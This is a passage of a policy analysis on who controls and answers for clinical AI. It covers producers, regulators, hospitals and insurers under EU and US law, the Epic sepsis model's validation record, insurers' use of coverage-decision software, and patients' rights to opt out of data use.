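Since May 2021, the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required producers to state what their device is for, manage its risks, provide clinical evidence, monitor the device after sale and report serious incidents. Software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs approval from an independent body. A device's intended purpose under the regulation depends partly on the producer's promotional material, so it is risky to promise more in a brochure than in the instructions.

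In the United States, a producer's duties depend heavily on whether its software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category through section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must advise health professionals rather than patients, and must not analyse medical images. It must also let professionals review the basis for each recommendation, and the producer must not intend them to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exclusion, including for some programs that offer a single recommendation instead of a list.

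The exclusion therefore depends on what the producer intends and what the screen shows, not on how doctors use it. The dermatology experiment with CORA gives reason to worry, because access to the sources did not reliably protect physicians from wrong answers.

Producers of software that counts as a medical device need evidence that it is safe and effective, and usually the FDA's permission to sell it. They can ask the agency to approve planned updates in advance. If it agrees, they can make those updates without a new application each time.

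The FDA has no settled position on generative AI. On 18 August 2026, it issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

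The agency's ideas would still change what producers have to prove. According to the law firm Katten, the agency would rank devices on two scales, one for how independently they act and one for the clinical stakes. Testing would resemble the way doctors qualify, with a first part that Digital Health Insights compares to a "board exam", followed by a trial in clinical use. Producers might also have to monitor the foundation model their product is built on.

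A foundation-model developer could file information about its model with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. This puts the duty on the company that chose the model and decided to use it on patients, which is fair as long as that company can find out when the model changes.

### Who should answer for performance

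The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

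The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, was among those that sent recommendations to the FDA on 19 October. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the association had already asked for standards that developers and vendors would have to meet when evaluating their products after deployment.

Provider groups have an interest in giving this work to someone else, but their argument is sound for rare errors. If a fault affects one patient in 5,000, a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would expect to see it twice a year and could easily put it down to chance. A producer with 100 such customers would have about 200 cases, if the hospitals reported them. The argument is weaker for errors that arise from how one hospital uses a program, so hospitals also need to do some of their own testing.

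Not every doctors' organisation wants developers to bear all the liability. Ten days after the comment period closed, the American Medical Association published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) states the industry's case most fully. The Chamber is a business federation whose members include healthcare systems as well as device makers and foundation-model companies. It accepts the two scales in principle and wants a producer's duties to rise gradually with risk. It argues that if a small difference in category brought a much heavier burden, companies would design their products to avoid the stricter category rather than to address the danger. It also asks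 for objective criteria and worked examples, since producers might otherwise describe similar devices differently.

The Chamber wants the FDA to count both the harm of a device sending people to a doctor when they do not need one and the harm of failing to send them when they do. The sepsis threshold involves the same trade-off. If regulators punished only missed cases, they would push every producer towards setting A, regardless of its effect on the wards.

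The Chamber prefers tests that measure how well a device does specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent help. It objects to tests of general "competency" because they could suggest that a system has human-like abilities. This concern is reasonable, and task-by-task results would also be more useful to a hospital deciding where to use the device. However, the Chamber does not want the FDA to write the standards alone, and producers who help write the standards for their own products may make them too easy to meet.

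Other industry groups want fewer new rules. RAPS reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, argued in an earlier round that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency had to update them. The technology association CTA favours flexible guidance and partnerships over burdensome mandates, but concedes that there are few established protocols for who should monitor these tools once they are in use. This gap makes voluntary arrangements less reassuring.

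The Chamber's most questionable request is that the FDA take account of any human who reviews the output before it reaches the patient, including that person's qualifications. A good reviewer makes a device safer. But if the mere presence of a doctor lowers a producer's duties, the producer benefits from adding an approval button even if the doctor has no time to read the output. The FDA recognises a similar problem with disclaimers. It says that an instruction to patients is still an instruction when it comes with advice to talk to their doctor, and the Chamber agrees.

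Price would test medical AI with as little clinician oversight as possible, partly because many places that could benefit from it have few clinicians. The results would show how the product performs by itself. A producer that wanted to include the benefit of clinician review could then run a second test with doctors working at their normal speed, and claim only the improvement they made. In Google's test of g-AMIE, the reviewers' edits made the diagnoses worse overall.

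## Hospitals, insurers and regulators

A producer can measure how many errors doctors catch at their normal working speed, but the hospital largely sets that speed by deciding how many doctors are on duty and how many outputs each has to check. The hospital also chooses the program, decides whether to test it on its own patients, appoints the people who monitor it, and can switch it off. A doctor who distrusts a sepsis program can ignore an alarm but cannot replace the program or add a nurse to the night shift.

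Often nobody in particular has the job of validating, monitoring and correcting the software. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum". Laws may well apply to the hospital, but nobody has clearly assigned this work, or the people assigned to it do not do it consistently. One of Agyei's cases is a sepsis program that many American hospitals used before anyone outside the company that made it had published a large test of it.

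### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, developed its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model calculated a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic's own documents reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

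In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Across 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 6,971 stays, including only 843 (33%) of the 2,552 with sepsis. Staff had already recognised most of these 843 cases, and only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The model therefore flagged about 38 stays for each patient it might have helped. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each flagged stay, that would be more than six hours of work per such patient.

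Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before it uses the model. The objection is partly fair, since a different threshold would have changed the number of alarms and missed cases. But the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76. If the model did need tuning, a hospital that turned it on without doing any could not rely on Epic's figures.

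A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues (2024) suggests why the figures can differ so much. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model did about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. It seems to have relied heavily on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes a model look accurate even when it is not very useful.

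A hospital can also switch off a program that goes wrong, as Michigan's did in April 2020. The model had begun to raise many spurious alarms when COVID-19 arrived, and the hospital's AI committee shut it down. Across 24 American hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the early weeks of the pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35%. An individual doctor would have noticed a bad week without seeing the overall trend.

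Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. Reported results for newer products are also much better. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter on AI in academic medical centres, describes a sepsis platform at the Cleveland Clinic that found 46% more cases than older tools and reduced false alerts tenfold. The clinic validated the platform locally before use and kept monitoring it. These are the clinic's own figures, but they are a reason not to judge today's sepsis software by a model from 2021.

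### Testing on local patients

A program can fail in a new place for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. Google's eye-screening system for diabetics, another of Agyei's cases, performed well in the laboratory. But in Thai clinics, it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to read, often because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms. Patients then had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy.

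Tests of overall accuracy can also miss unfairness. An American program, which Agyei also discusses, selected patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Its predictions were accurate, but Black patients tended to receive less care than equally ill white patients and therefore cost less, so the program gave them lower scores than their illnesses justified. A hospital could discover this only by comparing patients' health across groups.

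An expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls local validation "nonnegotiable", but many hospitals treat it as optional. In *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues reported that 65% of American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to test. The federal health technology office reported higher figures for 2024, about 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. The two analyses may not count partial testing in the same way, so the real improvement could be smaller. Both also rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows how good the tests were.

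Small hospitals are short of money, and they also see too few cases to measure an AI program's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis program for several months without showing anyone the alarms, and the program catches 40 of 50 cases. The true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If ten of the 50 patients belong to an ethnic minority and the program catches eight of them, the range for that group is 49% to 94%, so the hospital could not tell whether the program works equally well for them.

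Shared testing would help. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that sets voluntary standards, planned a national network of laboratories to test health AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reports that CHAI has about 3,000 members and had certified two laboratories. But the network has "quietly fallen away", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, and CHAI's head, Brian Anderson, now calls the idea a mistake. The federal health department had also turned against CHAI. Jim O'Neill, then the department's deputy secretary, called it a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups into joining. That danger is real if large technology companies help run the tests their smaller competitors must pass, but someone still needs to do the testing.

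CHAI still promotes model cards, which are standard forms listing what a hospital should know before it buys a program. CHAI says that vendors share as much as they can without giving away intellectual property. A federal rule of December 2023 similarly required developers of certified record systems to give users detailed information about their predictive tools (AMA, 2024). Two years later, the health department proposed dropping that requirement. Such information helps a hospital reject an unsuitable program, but a card with Epic's original figures would not have helped anyone foresee Michigan's figures.

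Hospitals also need to keep evaluating AI tools after buying them. In April 2026, a resolution proposed to the American Medical Association (AMA) recommended that hospital doctors meet regularly to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations (AMA, 2026). Doctors already review deaths and complications in this way. But a hospital that uses AI on most wards could have thousands of such patients a month, so reviewing a random sample plus every serious complication would be more realistic.

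### What European law asks of hospitals

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out what deployers of high-risk AI must do. Most of its duties are easy to apply to a sepsis program.

| Duty | What it could mean for the sepsis program |
|---|---|
| Follow the producer's instructions | Keep it off the children's ward if it is for adults |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Name staff who may overrule it, and relieve them of other work |
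| Use relevant and representative input data, where the deployer controls the data | Check that readings from new monitors reach it correctly |
| Monitor it, and suspend it and report if it may be dangerous | Stop the alarms and tell the producer and the authorities |
| Keep the automatic logs for at least six months | Be able to show what score a patient had and when |

The second duty nearly matches the definition of an agent in control, because it requires authority and support as well as knowledge. But the Act does not specify how much time counts as support. Article 26 also does not require a hospital to test a program on its own patients before using it. A hospital could follow the instructions, train its staff and keep its logs while using a program that misses two thirds of its sepsis cases.

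Like the Act's duties for producers, these do not yet apply. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as software that sorts emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

Hospitals can also take on a producer's duties under Article 25 if they substantially modify a high-risk system or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. This matters more now that hospitals can build their own tools. At a 2026 trade conference, Epic presented Agent Factory, which lets health systems design and deploy AI agents without writing code (Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up*). A hospital that uses it chooses the agent's instructions and tools, so it can no longer blame an outside designer for those choices.

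### Deciding what an agent may do

Hospitals check a newly hired surgeon's qualifications and grant privileges only for particular procedures. Eric Bressman, the physician who criticised Utah's reliance on Doctronic, asked in the Penn LDI interview what it would mean to credential AI tools locally.

The AMA's framework for AI agents, released in October 2026, takes a similar approach. It allows agents to perform clinical functions only if evidence supports them and their performance stays high (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The questions are also meant to guide liability and licensing (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). The AMA represents doctors and has an obvious interest in their keeping authority over agents, but asking for evidence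 before giving an agent more power would make sense whoever proposed it.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, suggest how a hospital could put this into practice. They propose five levels:

- **A0:** the software provides information.
- **A1:** it gives advice.
- **A2:** it prepares an action, such as an order, that a human must approve.
- **A3:** it acts within set limits without a human approving each case.
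- **A4:** it manages care and adapts as it goes.

The level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, not to the software as a whole. A hospital might let an agent book blood tests at A3 but keep it at A1 for changes to a patient's insulin dose. It would record these permissions and their conditions in what Liu and Liu call an "automation scope of practice", and support them with a safety case setting out the local evidence and remaining risks. If the conditions fail, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, the agent could drop from A3 to A2 whenever the laboratory's computer goes down.

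Under the proposal, the hospital controls kinds of cases in advance, as a designer does by setting a threshold. Liu and Liu say that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. They have not shown that the system works. The system still needs independent tests of whether different people would assign the same level to the same action, how much work it takes and whether it improves care.

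A hospital can enforce such permissions only if it controls the agent's access to its systems. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Anderson as saying in October 2026 that "there's a standoff right now" between many health systems and the frontier labs over who will control agents and be responsible for them. In most American states, he said, the healthcare provider is liable if a patient is harmed while the provider is using an AI tool. Health systems are deeply concerned about agents in high-risk uses, where clinicians may not know why an agent made a decision. They also fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

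Tanner quotes no frontier lab, and the backers of Anderson's organisation include both health systems and technology companies. Still, the dispute is easy to understand, because the hospital knows its patients and can refuse an agent access to the prescribing system, while the lab trains the model and can change how it behaves for every customer. If an agent deletes the wrong order after an update, the hospital may not have been able to foresee the error, and the lab may never have known that the agent could delete orders.

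Hospitals and labs have different kinds of control, so they should have different duties. A hospital should be responsible for what it allows an agent to access, whether it can stop the agent, and whether anyone reads the logs. A lab should give notice of changes and investigate failures that hospitals report. Large health systems have more power than rural clinics to demand these commitments from a lab in a contract.

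Providers and insurers had already accepted part of the work in their voluntary *Health Sector AI Commitments* (2023). They promised to analyse the risks of every frontier model they used, including commercial ones, to test uses before deployment and to monitor outcomes, but promised human review only "as needed". Those commitments predate agents that can act on hospital systems, and security is now a further concern. In August 2026, CHAI set up a group of nearly 100 industry leaders to write guidance on cyber risks from frontier models. Healthcare Dive reports that CHAI hopes to publish the guidance by the end of the year.

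### Liability insurers

If a patient sues, a liability insurer may pay the compensation and legal costs. The insurer can influence how hospitals use AI through the price, exclusions and conditions of its cover.

Insurers influence the use of AI most bluntly when they exclude it from cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several types of management and professional cover. These are not medical malpractice policies, so a hospital may have cover for a doctor who follows bad AI advice but none for a chatbot on its website that gives the same advice. A cautious hospital will probably not use a tool that no policy covers, so an exclusion can come close to a veto, but a blanket exclusion applies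 to well-tested and dangerous tools alike.

Conditions can be more precise. In 2025, Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay for losses if an AI tool starts to perform worse than expected. Before such a policy can be sold, someone has to measure how well the tool performs at the start, which many hospitals have not done. Some medical AI companies also carry malpractice insurance, including the maker of the IDx-DR eye test and, as Tanner reports, Doctronic. Anderson thinks this may be a sign that more technology companies will accept some of the liability.

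Whether an insurance discount persuades a hospital to test its AI on local patients depends on how the discount compares with the cost of testing. Suppose a hospital pays $2 million a year for insurance and its insurer offers 5% off if it does the testing. The discount is worth $100,000, so the hospital has a good financial reason to test if testing costs $60,000, but would need other reasons as well if it costs $150,000.

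In either case, the hospital decides. Liability insurers influence what others do and can fund efforts to control the software, but they do not control it themselves. They do not set the alarm threshold or see the patient's score, and they cannot stop a wrong order. They also learn slowly, because malpractice claims can take years to arrive and the software may have changed several times by then.

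### Health insurers

Health insurers pay for care, so they can make a clinical tool attractive or unaffordable. In 2020, Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for software that spots suspected strokes on brain scans and alerts a specialist. Eye tests like IDx-DR have had their own billing code since 2021. Like liability insurers, health insurers are in much the same position here: their payments affect how many hospitals buy a tool, but not how it reads a scan.

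Insurers are in a very different position when they use software to decide what to pay for. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns a company whose nH Predict tool estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth says that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions, and patients' families are suing the company over it. A Senate committee found that the insurer's refusal rate for this type of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though this does not prove that the software caused the rise. If the 1% target existed, employees had very little freedom to recommend a longer stay when they thought a patient needed one.

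Human review has not always given patients much protection. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the software was simple matching technology, not AI, and that most of the claims were for care that patients had already received. The case is relevant to the question of control whether or not the software was AI, because a doctor can't judge a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds.

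California responded with a law, SB 1120, which took effect in 2025. The AMA's brief explains that under this law, only a physician or another professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and an AI tool may not. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. The federal government had told private Medicare plans in February 2024 that AI may assist with coverage decisions but may not override the rules on medical necessity.

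Even if the law requires a doctor to make the refusal, that doctor could sign it without reading it. The AMA therefore also wants the reviewer to come from the relevant specialty, the patient's own doctor to have a chance to discuss the case before a refusal, and insurers to publish their approval, denial and appeal rates. In June 2026, its members adopted further policies on AI in coverage decisions, calling for transparency, accountability and physician oversight (AMA). Doctors are not neutral, because they would be paid for much of the care that insurers refuse, but published appeal rates would let outsiders check both sides. For example, if patients won 80% of their appeals, there would probably be a problem with how insurers made the original decisions.

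In January 2026, the government's Medicare program also began a six-state trial in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves. A clinician must confirm each refusal, but the company that employs the clinician earns more when it refuses more treatments.

A health insurer meets the definition of an agent in control of its own software. It chooses the tool and the targets, sees the results of appeals, and can reverse a refusal while the patient can still benefit. The doctor who signs its refusals may not meet the definition. Formally, the insurer controls only the payment, and the patient's doctor can still recommend the treatment. But a patient who cannot afford another two weeks in a nursing home usually has to go home if the insurer refuses to pay.

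### What regulators can see

Regulators mostly evaluate how others control AI, but they can also control it themselves, as Utah did when it set the conditions for its pilots to move to the next stage.

Once a device is on sale, the FDA can inspect the manufacturer, read its complaint files and demand corrections. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused within ten working days. Reports of deaths go to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and reports of injuries go to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices have no such duty, although eye-screening programs like IDx-DR are designed for use there.

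This reporting system works best when a device visibly breaks. A nurse will notice if a pump stops, but if a sepsis program fails to raise an alarm and the patient dies, staff will probably attribute the death to the disease. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on more than 800 AI devices and found fewer than 1,000 reports over more than a decade, most of them about a very small number of products. The reporting forms have no good way to record a program that has slowly become less accurate or that works badly for one group of patients, so the scarcity of reports on the other devices doesn't show that they were nearly harmless.

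The FDA also cannot monitor tools it does not regulate. It had not reviewed Epic's sepsis model before hospitals began using it, and a hospital that builds its own scheduling or triage agent may never contact the agency. Even for a device it has cleared, the FDA does not routinely learn how many patients the software assessed, how often doctors overrode it or how long they spent on each case. Without the number of patients, the agency cannot tell whether ten reported injuries mean a rate of one in a hundred or one in a million.

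European authorities will have stronger powers over high-risk systems. They will be able to demand a producer's documentation, training data and, under strict conditions, source code, and to ask deployers for their logs. But the six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. If a program misses a small tumour and the patient's cancer is found two years later, the record of what the program showed the radiologist may be gone unless another law or the hospital's own policy required keeping it.

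By December 2024, according to the AMA's brief, 19 American jurisdictions had adopted a model bulletin reminding insurers that AI-supported decisions must comply with insurance law. California's law also requires insurers' tools to be open to audit. An auditor who checked the time spent on each refusal could discover a pattern like the one ProPublica reported at Cigna, but would miss it by checking only whether a doctor had signed.

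## Patients as co-managers of their data

An auditor may be able to demand an insurer's records on its use of AI, but the patients in those records have much less say over them. European data protection law calls these patients "data subjects", the people the data describe, and gives them some rights. One proposal would give them a share in managing their data.

### The proposal and its argument

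Hille and colleagues quote a proposal that patients could be "comanagers of their data" and of the processes that use those data. It comes from an earlier paper on decision support systems, which two of them wrote with other researchers. A co-manager would have a say in who receives the data and in how the programs that use them run.

The proposal appears in only one sentence of the earlier paper, as an example of how individuals might exercise control. The paper does not specify which decisions patients would share in, whose decision would stand if a patient and a hospital disagreed, or whether patients would act alone or as a group.

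The argument behind the proposal has four steps:

1. Clinical AI depends on patients' data, and so on their willingness to share them.
2. Agreeing once is not enough for self-determination, because the uses of data change. People need continuing influence.
3. Rules about collecting data miss what software later infers from them.
4. Patients therefore need working means of controlling their data and what others do with them.

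Step 1 is right about data but only partly right about patients' willingness to share it. England and the European Union both let researchers use many health records unless the patient objects. Willingness still matters because many patients can opt out when they lose trust.

The AI model Foresight illustrates step 2. Researchers at two London universities developed it to predict patients' future health, using de-identified data from about 57 million people, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. Family doctors (GPs) had supplied some of these data for Covid-19 research. In June 2025, the Royal College of GPs objected to the use of these GP data to train AI, saying that doctors wanted to be sure nobody was using data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England then paused the project (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). Patients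 who were happy to help with pandemic research in 2020 had no chance to say whether they also agreed to the use of their data for Foresight.

Step 4 is the weakest because the first three steps show only that someone should keep control of the data after collection, and a regulator or an ethics committee could do that on patients' behalf. The best reason to involve patients themselves is that they disagree about which uses are acceptable, and no committee can know what each patient would accept.

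### Data sovereignty and reasonable inferences

The proposal is part of a wider ideal called data sovereignty, which concerns who can access and process a person's data. This differs from ordinary ownership. A patient cannot sensibly take her blood test results away from the hospital that treats her, but she can have a recognised say in who else uses them. Supporters of data sovereignty argue that patients have a real say only if institutions are set up to hear and act on it.

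They also criticise two traditional rules of data protection. Data minimisation means collecting no more than a task requires, and purpose limitation means using data only for the purpose stated when it was collected. Both rules focus on what goes into a system. But a program could combine a patient's missed appointments, prescriptions and postcode, each collected properly, and infer that she probably has a drinking problem. She never supplied that information, and it may be wrong.

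Individuals have little control over how others use their data to draw conclusions about them, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers call for changes to data protection law*. In 2019, the Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a remedy for high-risk inferences in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. Whoever draws such an inference would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference.

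The patient with the supposed drinking problem could then ask why missed appointments count as evidence, and explain that she missed hers because she cares for her father. This would bring her closer to controlling the process than any rule on data collection would. But she and the hospital might disagree about what is "reasonable". The hospital might think a 60% chance of a drinking problem is enough to justify a quiet question from a nurse, while she might think the evidence is far too weak to record. The right would give them a procedure for this dispute, but someone would still have to decide whether the inference was reasonable.

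### Consent, logs, opt-outs and trusts

Dynamic consent replaces a single signature with an online account where people can see which studies would use their data, agree or refuse study by study, and change their minds later. A patient could let a university train a cancer program on her scans and later refuse a drug company's request. The CHRIS health study in northern Italy, which has more than 13,000 participants, uses this approach. Dynamic consent suits study volunteers better than it suits the millions of people whose records come from ordinary care.

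Access logs show patients who has opened their records. A nurse who knows that her neighbour can read the log has a good reason not to open the neighbour's record, although the log does not block her from doing so. Estonians can already check their logs online. In May 2026, the doctors' union, the BMA, called for full audit trails in the NHS App, showing who has accessed confidential data and why (BMA, 2026). Such a log would not necessarily tell patients which AI systems had been trained on their records.

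An opt-out scheme shares patients' data unless they object. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* describes England's scheme, in which people can opt out by app, telephone, email or post to keep their confidential information out of research and planning. The choice stays in force, even after death, unless they change it. Where the opt-out applies, the person's full record is removed from the data before release, according to NHS Digital, the health service's former data agency.

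This opt-out does not cover several important uses of patient data. The national register of cancer and rare diseases and GP records each have a separate opt-out. Patients also cannot keep their data off the Federated Data Platform, software that the American company Palantir built to connect NHS data, though individual hospital trusts can decline to use it. Mathieson (2026) reports a minister's answer to this effect in *NHS patients can't opt out of Palantir's data platform*.

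Foresight was trained on the pandemic dataset, which respected the GP opt-out but not the national one, according to the privacy campaign group medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026). Someone who had used only the national opt-out could still be in the training data. In a complaint about the project, medConfidential (2025) said that NHS England treats de-identified records as entirely outside data protection rights.

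Data trusts would spare patients most decisions about their data. Members hand those decisions to trustees, who must act in the members' interests. In a data cooperative, such as MIDATA in Switzerland, members also vote on how the organisation is run. A trustee with a million records could share them only on condition that the producer tests its program on elderly patients, a condition no single patient could impose. But most health data trusts are still proposals or pilots, so nobody knows how well trustees would bargain.

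### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space (EHDS), adopted in 2025, will give patients several of these means by law.

| Right | What it allows | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Hiding all or part of one's record from health professionals | March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions; March 2031 for scans, test results and discharge reports |
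| See access | Finding out who opened which data and when, for at least three years afterwards | The same dates |
| Opt out in care | Keeping one's record out of the EHDS access services, if the country offers this | The same dates |
| Opt out of secondary use | Keeping identifiable data out of new projects in research, policy and AI training, without giving a reason | March 2029, though genetic data and some other types only enter the scheme in 2031 |

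Doctors may be able to see restricted data when a patient's vital interests require it, but the system must log this.

Secondary use means using data for something other than the patient's own care. The regulation allows this by default, and explicitly permits training and testing AI systems for health research that meets its conditions. Users need a permit and must work inside a secure computer environment. They may not use the data for advertising or to raise insurance prices for a person or group.

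Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026) explain the limits of the opt-out in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, which gives non-binding advice to national authorities. The opt-out does not cover anonymised data, and it does not automatically apply in another country where the patient gets treatment. A country may also let bodies with public health tasks use opted-out data for certain purposes under strict conditions.

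Most importantly for AI, the opt-out is not retroactive. If a company gets its permit on 9 May and a patient opts out on 10 May, the company may keep using her data. Misek and colleagues defend this rule because researchers could not check earlier results if the data kept changing. Patients will be able to look up who has permits and for what purpose, but not which projects excluded their data.

### How many people use their opt-out

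In November 2024, 3,619,104 people, or 5.40% of those registered with a GP practice in England, had a national data opt-out (NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*). About 3.3% had the separate GP opt-out in March 2025, according to medConfidential.

Most of the increase in national opt-outs came in a few weeks of 2021, when the NHS planned a new collection of GP data. Kelly reports in *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* that more than 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June. The health minister James Frith says the episode raised the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%, while medConfidential puts the starting rate at 2.2%. Frith's starting figure is probably too low, since there were already 1.6 million opt-outs in July 2018, nearly 3% of the population.

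The opt-out rate has begun to rise again. In a letter of August 2026, Frith reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months and expressed concern that mistrust of Palantir was making people less willing to share data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, notes that these opt-outs represent only about 0.1% of England's population.

Low use of the opt-out does not prove that people are content. In polls that medConfidential cites, around 20% of people believe they have opted out, but only 5% have. When pollsters describe the current rules neutrally, nearly half say they would opt out. medConfidential campaigns for stronger opt-outs, and people often do less than they tell pollsters they would, but neither point easily explains the gap between 20% and 5%.

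People who say they have opted out do not seem hostile to technology. In a British survey, 42% of them supported using patient data to develop digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* interprets this to mean that they want control and worry about misuse. But 41% of respondents who were comfortable with the use of their own data also said they had opted out. Many of the people who said they had opted out must therefore be mistaken, so the results describe those who think they have opted out better than those who have.

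### The work of managing data

Sick people produce the most data and often have the least energy to manage them. If a patient with kidney failure received 50 requests a year under dynamic consent and spent ten minutes on each, she would spend more than eight hours a year on them, on top of dialysis. Opting out is already laborious in England. According to medConfidential, a parent who wants to opt a whole family out of everything has needed a paper form for the GP, an online process for each person over 13 and a different paper form for younger children. NHS England calls the choices complex and potentially confusing in *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice*, its account of a public consultation.

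This is a good argument against requiring every patient to manage their data actively, but a weaker one against giving them the option. The kidney patient could give one standing instruction, such as "universities yes, companies no", or leave the decisions to a trustee. Misek and colleagues recommend helplines, printed material in clinics and testing the forms with patients, so that people can exercise their right to choose in practice. A right can also matter even if people rarely use it. Most of those who opted out in June 2021 had presumably ignored the option for years, and the NHS delayed its plan.

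### When some groups withdraw

Researchers worry that opt-outs will bias their data. The size of the bias depends on how many people opt out and how much they differ from those who stay. If 5% of patients opt out, and 10% of them have a certain disease compared with 2% of everyone else, the true rate is 2.4% but the remaining records show 2.0%. That error is noticeable, but it takes a fivefold difference in disease rates to produce it. If half of the patients opted out, with the same disease rates in each group, the true rate would be 6% and the records would still show 2%.

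At present rates, opt-outs probably do little damage to most large studies, though they could do more to research on small ethnic groups or rare diseases. medConfidential goes further, saying that the best evidence shows no material effect and that official figures show little variation between rich and poor areas. Tazare (2024), in *NHS national data opt outs*, examined how opt-outs vary by age, sex, region and deprivation, but used hypothetical examples to discuss the consequences for research. There is little direct evidence of harm, though that could change if everyone who believes they have opted out actually did.

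A health service could reduce the risk by letting patients refuse some uses of their data and allow others. A patient who objects only to companies using her data might stay in a university's study if the form let her exclude companies alone. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) allows countries to offer such choices. But research across borders becomes harder if each country designs its own, which is one reason patient advocates want harmonised rules (BBMRI-ERIC's *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025)).

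### Data about relatives

Some health data concern several people. If a woman discloses her genome, she also reveals something about her brother, who shares about half of her genetic variation and may have opted out of sharing data. In 2018, Yaniv Erlich and colleagues estimated in *Science* that a genetic database covering only 2% of a population could contain a third cousin or closer relative of almost anyone in it. Ordinary notes raise the same problem when a doctor writes that the patient's mother had breast cancer at 41.

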